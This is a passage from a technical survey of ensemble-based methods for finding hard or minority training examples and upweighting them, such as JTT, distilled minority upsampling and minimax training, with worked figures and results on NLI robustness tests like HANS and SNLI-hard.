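| Missed by all | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

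Disagreement needs no labels, so it also works on unlabeled data. The other signals use errors or losses, which require labels. The label matters when every member makes the same mistake, as in the last row of the table. Disagreement is then zero, as it is for the easy example, while the vote share is at its maximum.

Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, study a decomposition that makes this precise. For one example with a fixed label y, the average loss of the members splits into two parts:

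$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ell_{im} = -\log \bar{p}_i(y) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}(\bar{p}_i \,\|\, p_{im})$$

Here p̄ is the ensemble's central prediction, which we get by averaging the logarithms of the members' probabilities, exponentiating, and rescaling the results to add up to one. KL is another measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The first part, the bias, is the distance from the central prediction to the label. The second, the variance, is the spread of the members around the central prediction and doesn't involve the label. In the split example, the average loss of 1.20 is 0.69 bias and 0.51 variance. In the example that all members miss, the loss of 3.00 is all bias.

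Loss variance behaves differently from this label-free variance, because loss changes steeply when the probability of the true label is small. Suppose four members all choose the wrong label and give the true one probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. The loss variance is 0.77. With the opposite label, the same predictions would all be correct and the loss variance would be 0.001. Loss variance can therefore flag an example that every member gets wrong, if some members are more confident in the mistake than others.

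### Recall and precision

A flagging rule can fail by missing minority examples or by flagging too many others. *Recall* is the share of minority examples that the rule flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged examples that are minority examples.

Suppose minority examples make up 10% of a training set, and each model errs on 40% of minority examples and 5% of majority examples. Flagging one model's errors then gives a recall of 40%. The flagged minority examples make up 4% of the training set and the flagged majority examples 4.5%, so the precision is 4/8.5, or 47%.

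Now take eight such models and assume that their errors are independent. The chance that all eight get a minority example right is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, so the any-error rule finds 98% of the minority examples. But it also flags 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, of the much larger majority, and precision falls to about 25%. For a higher threshold, the chance that at least k of M models err on an example is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{M} \binom{M}{j} q^j (1-q)^{M-j}$$

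where q is the chance that one model errs on it. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, use this formula to analyse a rule that marks an example if x of m classifiers misclassify it. Their aim was the opposite of upsampling, since they discarded the marked examples as probable label errors.

The middle columns below assume independent errors. The last two assume that all eight models miss the same 20% of minority examples and the same 2% of majority examples, perhaps because those examples are very difficult or mislabeled. The other errors remain independent, and each model's overall error rates are unchanged.

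| Rule | Recall, independent | Precision, independent | Recall, partly shared | Precision, partly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 40% | 47% | 40% | 47% |
| At least 1 of 8 errs | 98% | 25% | 92% | 30% |
| At least 2 of 8 err | 89% | 63% | 71% | 65% |
| At least 3 of 8 err | 68% | 93% | 46% | 70% |
| At least 5 of 8 err | 17% | 99.9% | 22% | 55% |

If the models' errors are independent, flagging the examples that at least five of eight models misclassify gives 99.9% precision but finds only 17% of the minority. Requiring only two models to err gives higher precision than a single model and finds more of the minority. But if every model misclassifies the same 2% of majority examples, the precision of the five-of-eight rule drops to 55%, because those examples pass any threshold.

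If the models make exactly the same errors, every rule in the table gives 40% recall and 47% precision, and the seven extra models add nothing. Brodley and Friedl make the same point about majority votes. The gain from an ensemble therefore depends on how much its members' errors differ.

The choice of rule also affects the makeup of the next training set. Suppose that set includes six copies of each flagged example, as JTT does on MNLI. With a single detector, minority examples make up 21% of the set, up from 10%. With eight independent detectors and the any-error rule, they make up 20%, because the rule also flags many majority examples. However, nearly all minority examples get extra copies under this rule, compared with two in five under a single detector. Requiring two errors instead of one raises the minority share to 32%.

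### How much do models that differ only in their seed disagree?

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, provide a check on the assumption of independence. They trained BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained model, varying only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label. On 9,815 held-out sentence pairs, all 100 models had accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs.

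All 100 models got the same 6,526 pairs right, so the any-error rule with all of them would flag the other 34%, about twice as many as a single model gets wrong. If errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, eight models would be enough to flag 75%. All 100 models also got the same 526 pairs wrong, about a third of each model's errors. Under the same assumptions, there would almost certainly be no such pairs.

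Some of these 526 pairs are arguably mislabeled, and others require counting or knowing how long a forearm is. Some are minority examples for the word-overlap shortcut. In one premise, a man leaves his horse Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, but in the hypothesis he borrows Whitebelly. Disagreement would not flag such a pair strongly, because all the models predict the wrong label.

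On HANS, the artificial test set for word overlap, the 100 models differed much more. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on pairs whose hypothesis reuses the premise's words in a different order and isn't entailed, and from 0% to 66% on simple swaps of subject and object. A detector from the top of that range would miss many minority examples of this kind because it had partly learned to handle them. A group of detectors is likely to include some that rely more on the shortcut. On the five other main categories, though, the models performed fairly consistently.

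The runs also seem to fall into two types. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. They found that models relying on word overlap and models using some grammar lie in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of low loss, separated from other basins by parameters with higher loss. Different seeds can thus lead to different solutions, not just small random variations of one solution.

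### Other ways to get different members

Models make more independent errors when they differ in more than their seed, at least for images. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared pairs of models from a set of 82 and counted the test images that exactly one model in each pair got right. They mostly used models with 74–78% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison. The count was lowest for models that differed only in their seed, and it rose for models that differed in training settings, architecture, training objective and training dataset, in that order.

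Models trained on different datasets differed systematically. CLIP, which learned from image–text pairs, did better on human-made objects, and an ordinary ImageNet network did better on nature. Models with different architectures also made different errors, but these did not follow particular classes. A different training set has another advantage for flagging minority examples, since it may lack the shortcut. But a model trained on it may not make the errors that reveal those examples.

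For language models, an option that takes less compute is to start from released models that were pretrained separately. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained and released 25 versions of BERT with different initial weights and data orders. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, so few researchers would do this just to build a detector, but training the released models on a new task takes little compute. Stacey and Rei used eight of them in their BERT ensembles to make the members vary as much as possible. The 100 models of McCoy and colleagues shared one pretrained BERT, so their high agreement may overstate how much these eight would agree.

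Members can also learn from different random subsets of the training data. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite earlier work in which such ensembles were no more accurate than one model trained on all the data. This matters less for detectors, which are used only for their errors, but weaker models also err on more majority examples. If each model in the example above erred on 10% of majority examples instead of 5%, the any-error rule would flag 57% of majority examples, and its precision would fall from 25% to 16%.

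Training on subsets also deals with memorisation, because a model can still misclassify examples it wasn't trained on. Brodley and Friedl split the training data into four parts and checked each part with classifiers trained on the other three parts. They used a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear model, which work in quite different ways. They hoped that at least one method would suit a correctly labelled exception that the others missed, so that a rule discarding only examples misclassified by all three would keep it.

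Gupta and colleagues give another reason to vary the data. If all members learn from the same training set, part of the variance that comes from the choice of data appears as bias instead. This means that some examples that every member gets wrong would have split the ensemble if its members had trained on different data. When Gupta and colleagues trained on resampled versions of a set of small photographs, their estimates of bias and variance improved, although the variance estimate was still too low.

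An ensemble's members can also come from a single training run. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses disagreement between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, to decide which inputs a classifier should decline to classify. This adds little computation and resembles how Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tracked one model's mistakes over time.

How much members disagree also depends on the task. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system in which nine language models vote to detect harmful German social media posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the models scored 0.83 on one subtask and 0.14 on another. Most of the disagreement seems to be between groups of models that differ in base model or training method, so the nine models may provide fewer than nine independent votes. Someone building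 a detector would need to measure agreement on their own task.

### Disagreement without labels

The idea of finding unusual examples through disagreement is older than its use for upsampling. Carlini and colleagues wanted to measure how well a dataset represents each of its examples. They trained models of different sizes on different subsets of the data and ranked examples by A_i, on the reasoning that many kinds of models should find a well-represented example easy. They compared this ranking with four others, based on:

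- the models' average confidence in their predictions
- how small a change to the image alters the prediction
- how much a model's output changes after further training on other data
- whether a model can still classify the example when noise during training prevents it from memorising individual examples

The five rankings correlated strongly with one another on four image datasets and also fit human judgment. In a study with 400 people, those asked to pick the least representative of nine images mostly chose low-ranked ones, and those asked for the most representative tended to choose higher-ranked ones. Carlini and colleagues also tried ranking examples by when a network first learned them, but dropped this because the order changed with the architecture. Methods such as JTT may have the same problem, because they rely on what a detector has learned by a certain point.

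Ensemble disagreement can miss unusual training examples that the models have memorised. Carlini and colleagues looked for training images on which the ensemble was confident and in agreement, but which the other measures ranked as outliers. In a collection of clothing photos, these included "shirts" that look like dresses or shorts, which the models had evidently memorised. Many such images are ambiguous or mislabeled, but a network can memorise a minority example in the same way, and disagreement then fails to flag it.

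They also tested whether unusual examples are useful for training, using the ranking based on small changes to the image. With only 5,000 training images, the most unusual handwritten digits worked best and gave almost 99% accuracy. For small color photographs in ten classes, a training set of that size worked better when it started at the 60th percentile of the ranking, where the images are more typical. With more than about 20,000 photographs, the most unusual ones worked better than the most typical ones. Giving rare examples extra weight may therefore help less when the training set does not yet contain enough ordinary ones.

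Instead of comparing individual models, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, compared two populations. They trained 30 ordinary networks and 30 networks that were pruned during training. Pruning removes the connections with the smallest weights by setting them to zero. Their rule flags an image if the most common prediction differs between the two populations:

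$$\text{mode}_m \; \hat{y}^{\,\text{full}}_{im} \neq \text{mode}_m \; \hat{y}^{\,\text{pruned}}_{im}$$

Like other kinds of disagreement, this kind can be measured without labels. Taking the most common prediction across runs removes most of the randomness of single runs, so the remaining disagreement comes mainly from the loss of capacity.

Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy on ImageNet by only about 4 points, from 76.7% to 72.6%, but changed the most common prediction for 10.3% of the test images. An unpruned network got only 39.8% of a sample of these flagged images right, so they were hard even for models that had not been compressed. Based on these figures, the flagged set contains only roughly a quarter of the images that an unpruned network gets wrong.

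Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which were flagged. Of the flagged images, 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 44% required choosing between very similar classes, compared with 9%. Labels were wrong or inadequate for 20% of the flagged images and 9% of the others. On the celebrity portraits of CelebA, the flagged images disproportionately had rare attributes, which is the best sign that the rule finds minority examples. On ImageNet, it seems to find mostly images that are ambiguous or require fine distinctions.

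Recent tests have found disagreement among models to be an informative but unreliable sign of difficulty. *Stable but Hidden* (2026) used seven models of different kinds to predict the properties of pairs of materials, and checked whether the models disagreed more on difficult pairs. Over 60 pairs, the correlation between disagreement and difficulty was 0.62 (confidence interval 0.37 to 0.79). But the pairs came from four groups, and in one of them the correlation was −0.18, too small to distinguish from zero with 15 pairs. Testing only the other three groups would have overstated how well the signal carries over. The paper treats the overall result as provisional.

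*Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) used three classifiers to detect faults in machine bearings under operating conditions that were absent from the training data. Among cases that another uncertainty score had rated as safe, the error rate was 63.7% where the classifiers disagreed and 28.2% where they agreed. Disagreement was thus a useful warning, but no measure of disagreement could have flagged the errors in the unanimous predictions. Disagreement added little in a linear analysis that already included the other score, probably because that score contains a term for differences between models.

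### Loss variance across pruned models

Du and colleagues adapted the comparison of pruned models to language and also used each example's label. They pruned BERT to five levels, removing between 20% and 85% of its weights, and calculated each example's loss at every level. They used the variance of the five losses to measure the example's difficulty.

Pruning hurts a model's accuracy on some examples more than on others. Gururangan and colleagues had used a classifier that saw only the hypothesis to divide held-out MNLI pairs into easy and hard ones. With 40% of its weights removed, BERT was 16.1 points less accurate on the hard pairs than on the easy ones. With 85% removed, the gap was 22.7 points. As a model is pruned further, its loss therefore stays fairly steady on the easy pairs but rises on many hard ones. Pruning creates more directed diversity than changing random seeds does, because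 the most heavily pruned members of the ensemble tend to rely most on shortcuts.

Du and colleagues ranked the held-out pairs by loss variance and called the low-variance pairs easy and the rest hard. This matched the division by Gururangan and colleagues for 82.8% of the pairs. Their accuracy figures imply that about 56% of the pairs are easy, so calling every pair easy would match about 56%. Loss variance is therefore informative, but it puts about one pair in six in the wrong group. As with SNLI-hard, not every hard pair is a minority example.

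They do not use the measure to repeat hard examples. Instead, they make the teacher less confident on easy ones during knowledge distillation. First, they rescale the variance of each training example to a number between α and 1:

$$d_i = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{V_i - V_{\min}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

Then they raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power d_i and divide by the total, so that the results add up to one:

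$$s_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}^{\,d_i}}{\sum_k p_{ik}^{\,d_i}}$$

For MNLI, α is 0.5. Suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. If the example has the highest variance, d is 1 and the probabilities don't change. If it has the lowest variance, d is 0.5 and they become 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08. The student learns from these smoothed probabilities with a weight of 0.9 and from the true labels with a weight of 0.1. Training therefore does little to push the student's confidence above about 76% on an easy example like this one, which limits how strongly easy examples can reinforce a shortcut.

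Smoothing doesn't change the flagged examples, so it doesn't risk repeating mislabeled ones. But it also doesn't correct the teacher. If the teacher gets a hard example wrong, d is close to 1 and the student learns to copy the mistake almost unchanged, because only the small weight on the true label counters it.

Du and colleagues tested the method on BERT with 40% of its weights removed and on MiniLM, a distilled model of similar size. Besides HANS, the tests included FEVER, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim. FEVER's symmetric test set is built so that the claim's wording no longer predicts the answer.

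| Training method | HANS, pruned BERT | HANS, MiniLM | FEVER symmetric, pruned BERT | FEVER symmetric, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.7% | 51.4% | 57.2% | 53.4% |
| Distillation | 56.2% | 53.7% | 58.4% | 56.5% |
| Distillation, equal smoothing for all examples | 56.5% | 53.8% | 60.7% | 56.9% |
| JTT | 56.3% | 55.7% | 58.1% | 53.8% |
| Distillation, smoothing by difficulty | 58.6% | 57.8% | 61.9% | 58.0% |

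Smoothing by difficulty did best in every column, and accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs did not fall. The pruned model came close to the full BERT model's 59.8% on HANS and beat its 58.9% on this FEVER set. Compared with ordinary training, MiniLM gained 1.7 points on hard held-out MNLI pairs and lost 0.3 on easy ones.

The margins over the other methods are uncertain because each figure is an average over three runs. Tu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.4 points on HANS between runs of BERT. If these models vary as much, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 2.8 points. MiniLM's gain of 6.4 points over ordinary training is then probably real, but its lead of 2.1 points over JTT could be due to chance. JTT was also at a disadvantage because it used ordinary training without distillation.

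The fairest test of the difficulty measure is the comparison with equal smoothing, which is meant to differ only in how it distributes the smoothing. Smoothing by difficulty scored 2.1 and 4.0 points higher on HANS. Equal smoothing used d = 0.9 for every example, which Du and colleagues describe as the same level of smoothing. But if most examples have a variance near the minimum, smoothing by difficulty smooths most predictions much more strongly than that. Part of the gain could then come from more smoothing overall rather than from choosing the right examples.

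The method helped less on PAWS, whose pairs share nearly all their words. On 8,000 PAWS pairs made from Wikipedia text, it raised pruned BERT's score from 46.6% with ordinary training to 47.6%, and MiniLM's from 46.8% to 47.0%. On 677 question pairs, both models gained about two points but scored only 34.3% and 33.4%. This fits the earlier finding that such pairs stay difficult even with thousands of similar training examples.

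## What did ensemble-guided upsampling achieve on adversarial language tests?

Du and colleagues softened the teacher's predictions without changing the mix of training examples. Stacey and Rei instead leave the predictions unsoftened and change the mix. Their method, distilled minority upsampling (DMU), repeats flagged examples while the student learns from the teacher. They first described it in *Improving Robustness in Knowledge Distillation Using Domain-Targeted Data Augmentation* (2023), an early version of their paper, and used more random seeds in the version published in 2024.

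The main experiments below use models with 4 million to 355 million parameters. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) later found in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* that fine-tuned large language models are more accurate than such models on NLI data from other sources. The scores therefore show what upsampling did for the models of that period.

### Distilled minority upsampling

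DMU has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the teacher and the student on the labeled training data in the ordinary way. The student gets two passes in most experiments.
2. Run the student on the same data and flag the examples it misclassifies. In the ensemble version, fine-tune seven more models of the student's architecture and flag an example if any of the eight gets it wrong.
3. Build the distillation data from six copies of each flagged example and one copy of every other example.
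4. Continue training the student on these data, now to match the teacher's probabilities. This takes up to ten passes at a much lower learning rate.

The ensemble version of step 2 uses the any-error rule. The six copies in step 3 are JTT's setting for MNLI, so the number was not tuned for SNLI-hard.

The loss in step 4 is the squared difference between the two models' probabilities:

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \left(p_{n,c} - q_{n,c}\right)^2$$

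Here p_{n,c} is the probability that the student gives to label c on example n, and q_{n,c} is the teacher's probability. With E teachers, the student matches their average:

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \left(p_{n,c} - \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} q_{i,n,c}\right)^2$$

A labeled example counts towards the loss only if the teacher predicts the correct label or gives it a higher probability than the student does. Suppose the correct label is entailment, but the teacher predicts neutral, with probabilities of 0.30 for entailment, 0.60 for neutral and 0.10 for contradiction. If the student's probabilities are 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, the example counts because the teacher gives entailment a higher probability. Its loss is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and six copies add up to 0.48. If the student's probabilities are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, the example is excluded, since matching the teacher would lower the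 student's probability for entailment.

In this step, the labels only decide which examples count, and the teacher provides all of the student's targets. So six copies of a mislabeled example should do less harm than in JTT, where each copy trains the model on the wrong label. If the teacher confidently rejects the wrong label, the copies either pull the student towards the teacher's answer or drop out. They do harm mainly when the teacher has also learned the wrong label.

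Stacey and Rei tested three variants. The simplest uses one student as the detector and one teacher. The second uses eight detectors and one teacher, and the full variant uses eight detectors and the average of eight teachers. Extra detectors add few parameters when the student is small. Eight copies of TinyBERT, the smallest student, have 35 million parameters in total, about a third as many as one BERT.

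### Results on SNLI-hard

The main experiment distils BERT into TinyBERT on SNLI and is mainly concerned with performance on SNLI-hard. The distillation and DMU scores below are averages over ten random seeds, while the ordinary fine-tuning score comes from a single run.

| Training method | Full SNLI test set | SNLI-hard | Remaining test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.25% | 56.98% | 88.8% |
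| JTT | 76.25% | 55.93% | 86.3% |
| Plain distillation | 80.34% | 60.02% | 90.4% |
| DMU, one detector | 80.25% | 65.94% | 87.4% |
| DMU, eight detectors | 80.88% | 66.42% | 88.1% |
| DMU, eight detectors and eight teachers | 81.01% | 66.48% | 88.2% |

Stacey and Rei report the first two columns of scores. The last column follows from them and is explained below.

The full variant beats ordinary fine-tuning by 9.5 points on SNLI-hard. Plain distillation accounts for 3.0 points, and upsampling the training examples that one student gets wrong adds another 5.9. The seven extra detectors add 0.5, and the seven extra teachers add less than 0.1. Most of the gain therefore comes from upsampling during distillation, which does not require an ensemble. Upsampling the teacher's errors instead of the student's gave a much smaller gain.

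The results were in the same order in the early version of the paper, which averaged three runs: 65.53% with one detector, 66.22% with eight detectors, and 66.26% with eight detectors and eight teachers. That makes the small benefit of extra detectors more believable, though the two sets of runs may overlap. If all the students in a comparison start from the same fine-tuned model, averaging over different seeds also won't show how much the result depends on which examples that model happened to get wrong.

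The benefit may be small partly because the eight TinyBERT detectors are too similar. They probably share one pretrained model and differ only in their seed, unlike the members of the BERT ensembles. The any-error rule also adds majority examples to the flagged set, which may offset some of the benefit.

JTT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning here, but this is weak evidence of DMU's advantage over the original JTT, because Stacey and Rei used Du and colleagues' version, which flags the teacher's errors and then trains the student on labels alone. DMU differs from that version in both how it detects minority examples and how it trains the student. A version that used ordinary fine-tuning but repeated the examples the student got wrong would show how much distillation contributes, but the comparison does not include one.

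Smoothing the teacher's predictions equally on all examples didn't help either. It scored 60.07% on SNLI-hard, compared with 60.02% for plain distillation.

### The exchange between hard and easy pairs

DMU raised accuracy on SNLI-hard by about six points but barely changed accuracy on the full test set, which includes SNLI-hard, so accuracy on the other test pairs must have fallen.

Those pairs are the ones that the hypothesis-only classifier gets right, and they can be called easy. By the counts of Vu and colleagues, 3,261 of the 9,824 test pairs are hard, which leaves 6,563 easy ones. Accuracy on the full set is the average of the two parts, weighted by size, so

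$$a_{\text{easy}} = \frac{9824\, a_{\text{full}} - 3261\, a_{\text{hard}}}{6563}$$

The formula gives a score on the easy pairs of 90.4% for plain distillation and 87.4% for DMU with one detector. Gururangan and colleagues reported all three scores for three older models, and the formula comes within half a point of their easy-pair figure each time.

DMU with one detector gets about 193 more hard test pairs right than plain distillation but about 202 more easy pairs wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

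The extra detectors look more useful by this count. With eight detectors instead of one, the model classifies about 16 more hard pairs and 46 more easy ones correctly. Most of the ensemble's benefit is therefore that upsampling loses fewer easy pairs. Perhaps a larger flagged set, with more majority examples in it, distorts the training data less. Compared with plain distillation, DMU with eight detectors gets about 209 more hard pairs right and 156 fewer easy ones.

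Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common hard pairs are where the model will be used. With one detector, DMU beats plain distillation only if more than about 34% of the pairs are hard; in the SNLI test set, 33% are. With eight detectors, this threshold falls to 27%. Both thresholds hold only if accuracy on each kind of pair stays the same when the proportions change.

The detector's errors may explain the exchange. After ordinary fine-tuning, TinyBERT misclassifies 43% of the hard test pairs and 11% of the easy ones. If its error rates are the same on the training data, it flags about 22% of the training set, and about two thirds of the flagged pairs are hard. Including six copies of each flagged pair would raise the share of hard pairs from a third to a half. The hypothesis-only classifier was right on two thirds of the original pairs but would be right on only half of the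 new mix. Relying on the wording of the hypothesis therefore helps the student less during training, and the student misclassifies some easy pairs that the wording had helped it get right.

The larger BERT teacher does better on both kinds of pair, getting 80.3% of the hard ones and 95.7% of the easy ones right, so improving on one kind need not mean getting worse on the other. TinyBERT may be too small to learn enough about how the sentences relate to make up for the clues it stops using.

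Part of the gain may also have a less favorable explanation. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing easy examples can create new clues. Removing the contradictions that contain "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, where it becomes a clue for those labels. SNLI-hard is what remains after such a filter. A student could score better on it partly by learning that "no" is a weaker sign of contradiction, or even a sign against it, without getting better at inference. This too would raise accuracy on hard pairs and lower it on easy ones. A test set in which the wording of the hypothesis is unrelated to the label would help distinguish the two explanations.

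### A stronger student gains little

Both the trade-off and the gain almost disappear when the student is BERT. The table below shows results with one detector for three combinations of teacher and student. DeBERTa, a later model with 184 million parameters, gets 84.6% on SNLI-hard. Each cell shows plain distillation first and DMU second, and the last column is again calculated from the other two.

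| Teacher and student | Full SNLI test set | SNLI-hard | Easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, TinyBERT | 80.34% → 80.25% | 60.02% → 65.94% | 90.4% → 87.4% |
| DeBERTa, TinyBERT | 80.24% → 79.41% | 59.85% → 65.39% | 90.4% → 86.4% |
| DeBERTa, BERT | 91.04% → 91.17% | 81.26% → 81.62% | 95.9% → 95.9% |

With the same DeBERTa teacher, DMU improves accuracy on SNLI-hard by 5.5 points for TinyBERT and 0.4 for BERT, so the difference comes from the student. The gain for BERT is statistically significant (p = 0.013), but it amounts to only about 12 more correct predictions on the 3,261 hard pairs. DMU also closes less of the gap between student and teacher for BERT (about 11%) than for TinyBERT (22%).

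BERT makes fewer mistakes than TinyBERT, so it flags fewer pairs and the training mix changes less. The mistakes that remain are also less likely to come from a clue in the hypothesis. Some come from wrong labels, which the hand check by Vu and colleagues found in about 6% of the hard pairs. After plain distillation, BERT gets 19% of SNLI-hard wrong, so up to about a third of those errors could come from wrong labels, which repeating training examples cannot correct.

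The stronger teacher did not help TinyBERT. With DeBERTa as the teacher, DMU gained about 181 hard pairs and lost 262 easy ones. Part of the larger loss may come from longer training. Stacey and Rei ran the distillation to the end in this experiment, while the BERT teacher's runs could stop early if accuracy on ordinary validation data failed to improve for five passes. Stopping early in this way favors students that keep their accuracy on easy pairs, as does tuning by average accuracy.

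### Results on HANS

For HANS, the artificial test set for the word-overlap shortcut, Stacey and Rei used MNLI as training data. The teacher was RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, and the student was DistilRoBERTa, with 83 million. They report results only for the full variant of DMU.

| Model | MNLI, matched | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, the teacher | 89.6% | 76.6% |
| DistilRoBERTa, ordinary fine-tuning | 83.8% | 59.9% |
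| DistilRoBERTa, plain distillation | 84.1% | 61.8% |
| DistilRoBERTa, full DMU | 84.2% | 65.9% |

DMU gained 4.1 points over plain distillation on HANS and lost nothing on MNLI. This student is nearly as large as BERT, so a student of that size can still benefit from upsampling. However, the comparison changes the detectors, the upsampling and the number of teachers at once. The extra teachers had almost no effect on SNLI-hard, but they may matter more on HANS, where individual models differ a lot.

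The gain is also uncertain because HANS scores vary so much between runs. With the spread that Tu and colleagues found, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of 1.5 points, so a gain of 4.1 points is probably real. With three runs, as in the early version's main experiments, it could be chance. The two HANS scores may be three-run averages, since they already appear in the early version.

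Other ways of training the same student reached similar scores with extra data. MATE-KD and ComKD, two distillation methods that add about 393,000 altered training pairs, scored 63.6% and 68.6% on HANS. They were also two to three points more accurate than DMU on MNLI. Stacey and Rei also tried adding 4,695 unlabeled, machine-written pairs in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. With an ensemble of teachers, this scored 65.1% on HANS, almost the same as DMU. Unlike DMU, this approach requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

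### Learning the weights instead

DMU decides once which examples to repeat and gives them all the same number of copies. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, let a second network set the weights during training. The learner f, with parameters θ, tries to lower the weighted loss, while a small auxiliary network g, with parameters φ, tries to raise it:

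$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\phi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_\phi(x_i, y_i)\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here x_i is a sentence pair, y_i is its label and ℓ is the learner's loss. The auxiliary could raise the total by giving every example the maximum weight, so Korakakis and Vlachos rescale the weights in each batch to an average of 1. It can then raise the total only by moving weight to examples with a high loss. Suppose a batch has two examples with losses of 0.1 and 2.0. Equal weights give a total of 2.1, while weights of 0.2 and 1.8 give 3.62. Korakakis and Vlachos then add 1 to each weight, making them 1.2 and 2.8, so that easy examples always keep some influence.

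The auxiliary is a three-layer network that takes only an average of word vectors as input, so it ignores word order. It gives similar weights to examples with similar words and the same label, so it cannot weight every training example freely. Larger auxiliary networks tended to push all the weights to the maximum.

The learner starts with three passes of ordinary training, so that it picks up the shortcuts and its losses become informative. HANS scores were best with two or three of these passes and fell with fewer or more. The method therefore has a problem similar to JTT's, where someone must choose when to stop training the detector, although its example weights keep changing after the initial passes.

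With BERT as the learner, minimax training made large gains on three adversarial test sets. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Training data and adversarial test | Ordinary test, before → after | Adversarial test, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI and HANS | 84.4% → 83.6% | 62.6% → 72.8% |
| FEVER and its symmetric set | 85.7% → 85.4% | 55.1% → 62.5% |
| Question pairs and PAWS | 90.8% → 87.9% | 36.0% → 53.7% |

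The gain on PAWS is the largest but perhaps the least impressive. PAWS has two labels, so 53.7% is close to chance. The model may have stopped labeling every pair with high word overlap as a paraphrase, but still be unable to tell which pairs are paraphrases. It also lost 2.9 points on ordinary question pairs.

On SNLI-hard, minimax training raised BERT's accuracy only from 81.07% to 81.81%, about as little as DMU did with a BERT student, even though the same method gained ten points on HANS. BERT's small gain from DMU on SNLI-hard therefore doesn't mean that a model of this size can't benefit from upweighting. After ordinary training, its accuracy is already fairly high on SNLI-hard but not far above chance on HANS. Among larger models, those with higher starting scores on HANS gained less. BERT-large rose 5.7 points from 71.6%, and XLNet-large rose 2.5 points from 76.1%.

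When Korakakis and Vlachos reversed the order of the weights, so that the hardest examples got the lowest weights, accuracy on HANS fell to 59.6%, lower than with ordinary training. But easy examples are still useful. When the auxiliary could reduce their weights to zero, accuracy fell to 69.9% on HANS and 80.1% on MNLI.

The paper's sample of weighted examples is harder to interpret. One high-weight pair is a good minority example for the word-overlap shortcut. Its premise is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and its hypothesis is "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", labeled as a contradiction. But two of the four low-weight pairs labeled as entailments are not entailments. In one, the doctors visit the lawyer in the premise, but the lawyer visits the doctors in the hypothesis. Low weights make sense for such pairs only because their labels are wrong.

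A later comparison suggests that learned weights are hardly better than fixed ones. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) trained BERT on MNLI with several methods and averaged five runs of each. The stress tests in the last column probe other known weaknesses of NLI models.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
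| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 62.4% | 62.9% |
| JTT | 84.1% | 71.8% | 62.8% |
| Minimax training | 83.5% | 72.4% | 62.6% |
| Group DRO | 84.3% | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 66.5% |

Minimax training scores 0.6 points higher than JTT on HANS, about the standard deviation between runs, and 0.6 points lower on MNLI. JTT also gains more than nine points over ordinary training here, though it gained nothing in Stacey and Rei's experiment. The comparison that made DMU look so much better than JTT therefore tested JTT in a setting where it worked badly. The table does not include DMU, so it doesn't show whether DMU or JTT is better for the same student.

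InterpoLL, the new method in this comparison, also starts from a flagged set. Its detector is a single TinyBERT, and it flags the examples that this model misclassifies. Instead of repeating them, it mixes them into the other examples. For each unflagged example x_i, it picks a random flagged example x_j with the same label and trains on a blend of their internal representations:

$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\, f_{\text{enc}}(x_i) + \lambda\, f_{\text{enc}}(x_j)$$

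Here f_enc is the part of the model that turns a sentence pair into a vector, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the original example makes up at least half of the blend. The label stays the same. InterpoLL beat minimax training by 3.2 points on HANS and lost only 0.3 points on MNLI compared with ordinary training. It was also the only method in the table that clearly improved stress-test scores. JTT and minimax training scored slightly below ordinary training on those tests, despite their large gains on HANS.

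## Do strong teachers or weak students make better detectors?

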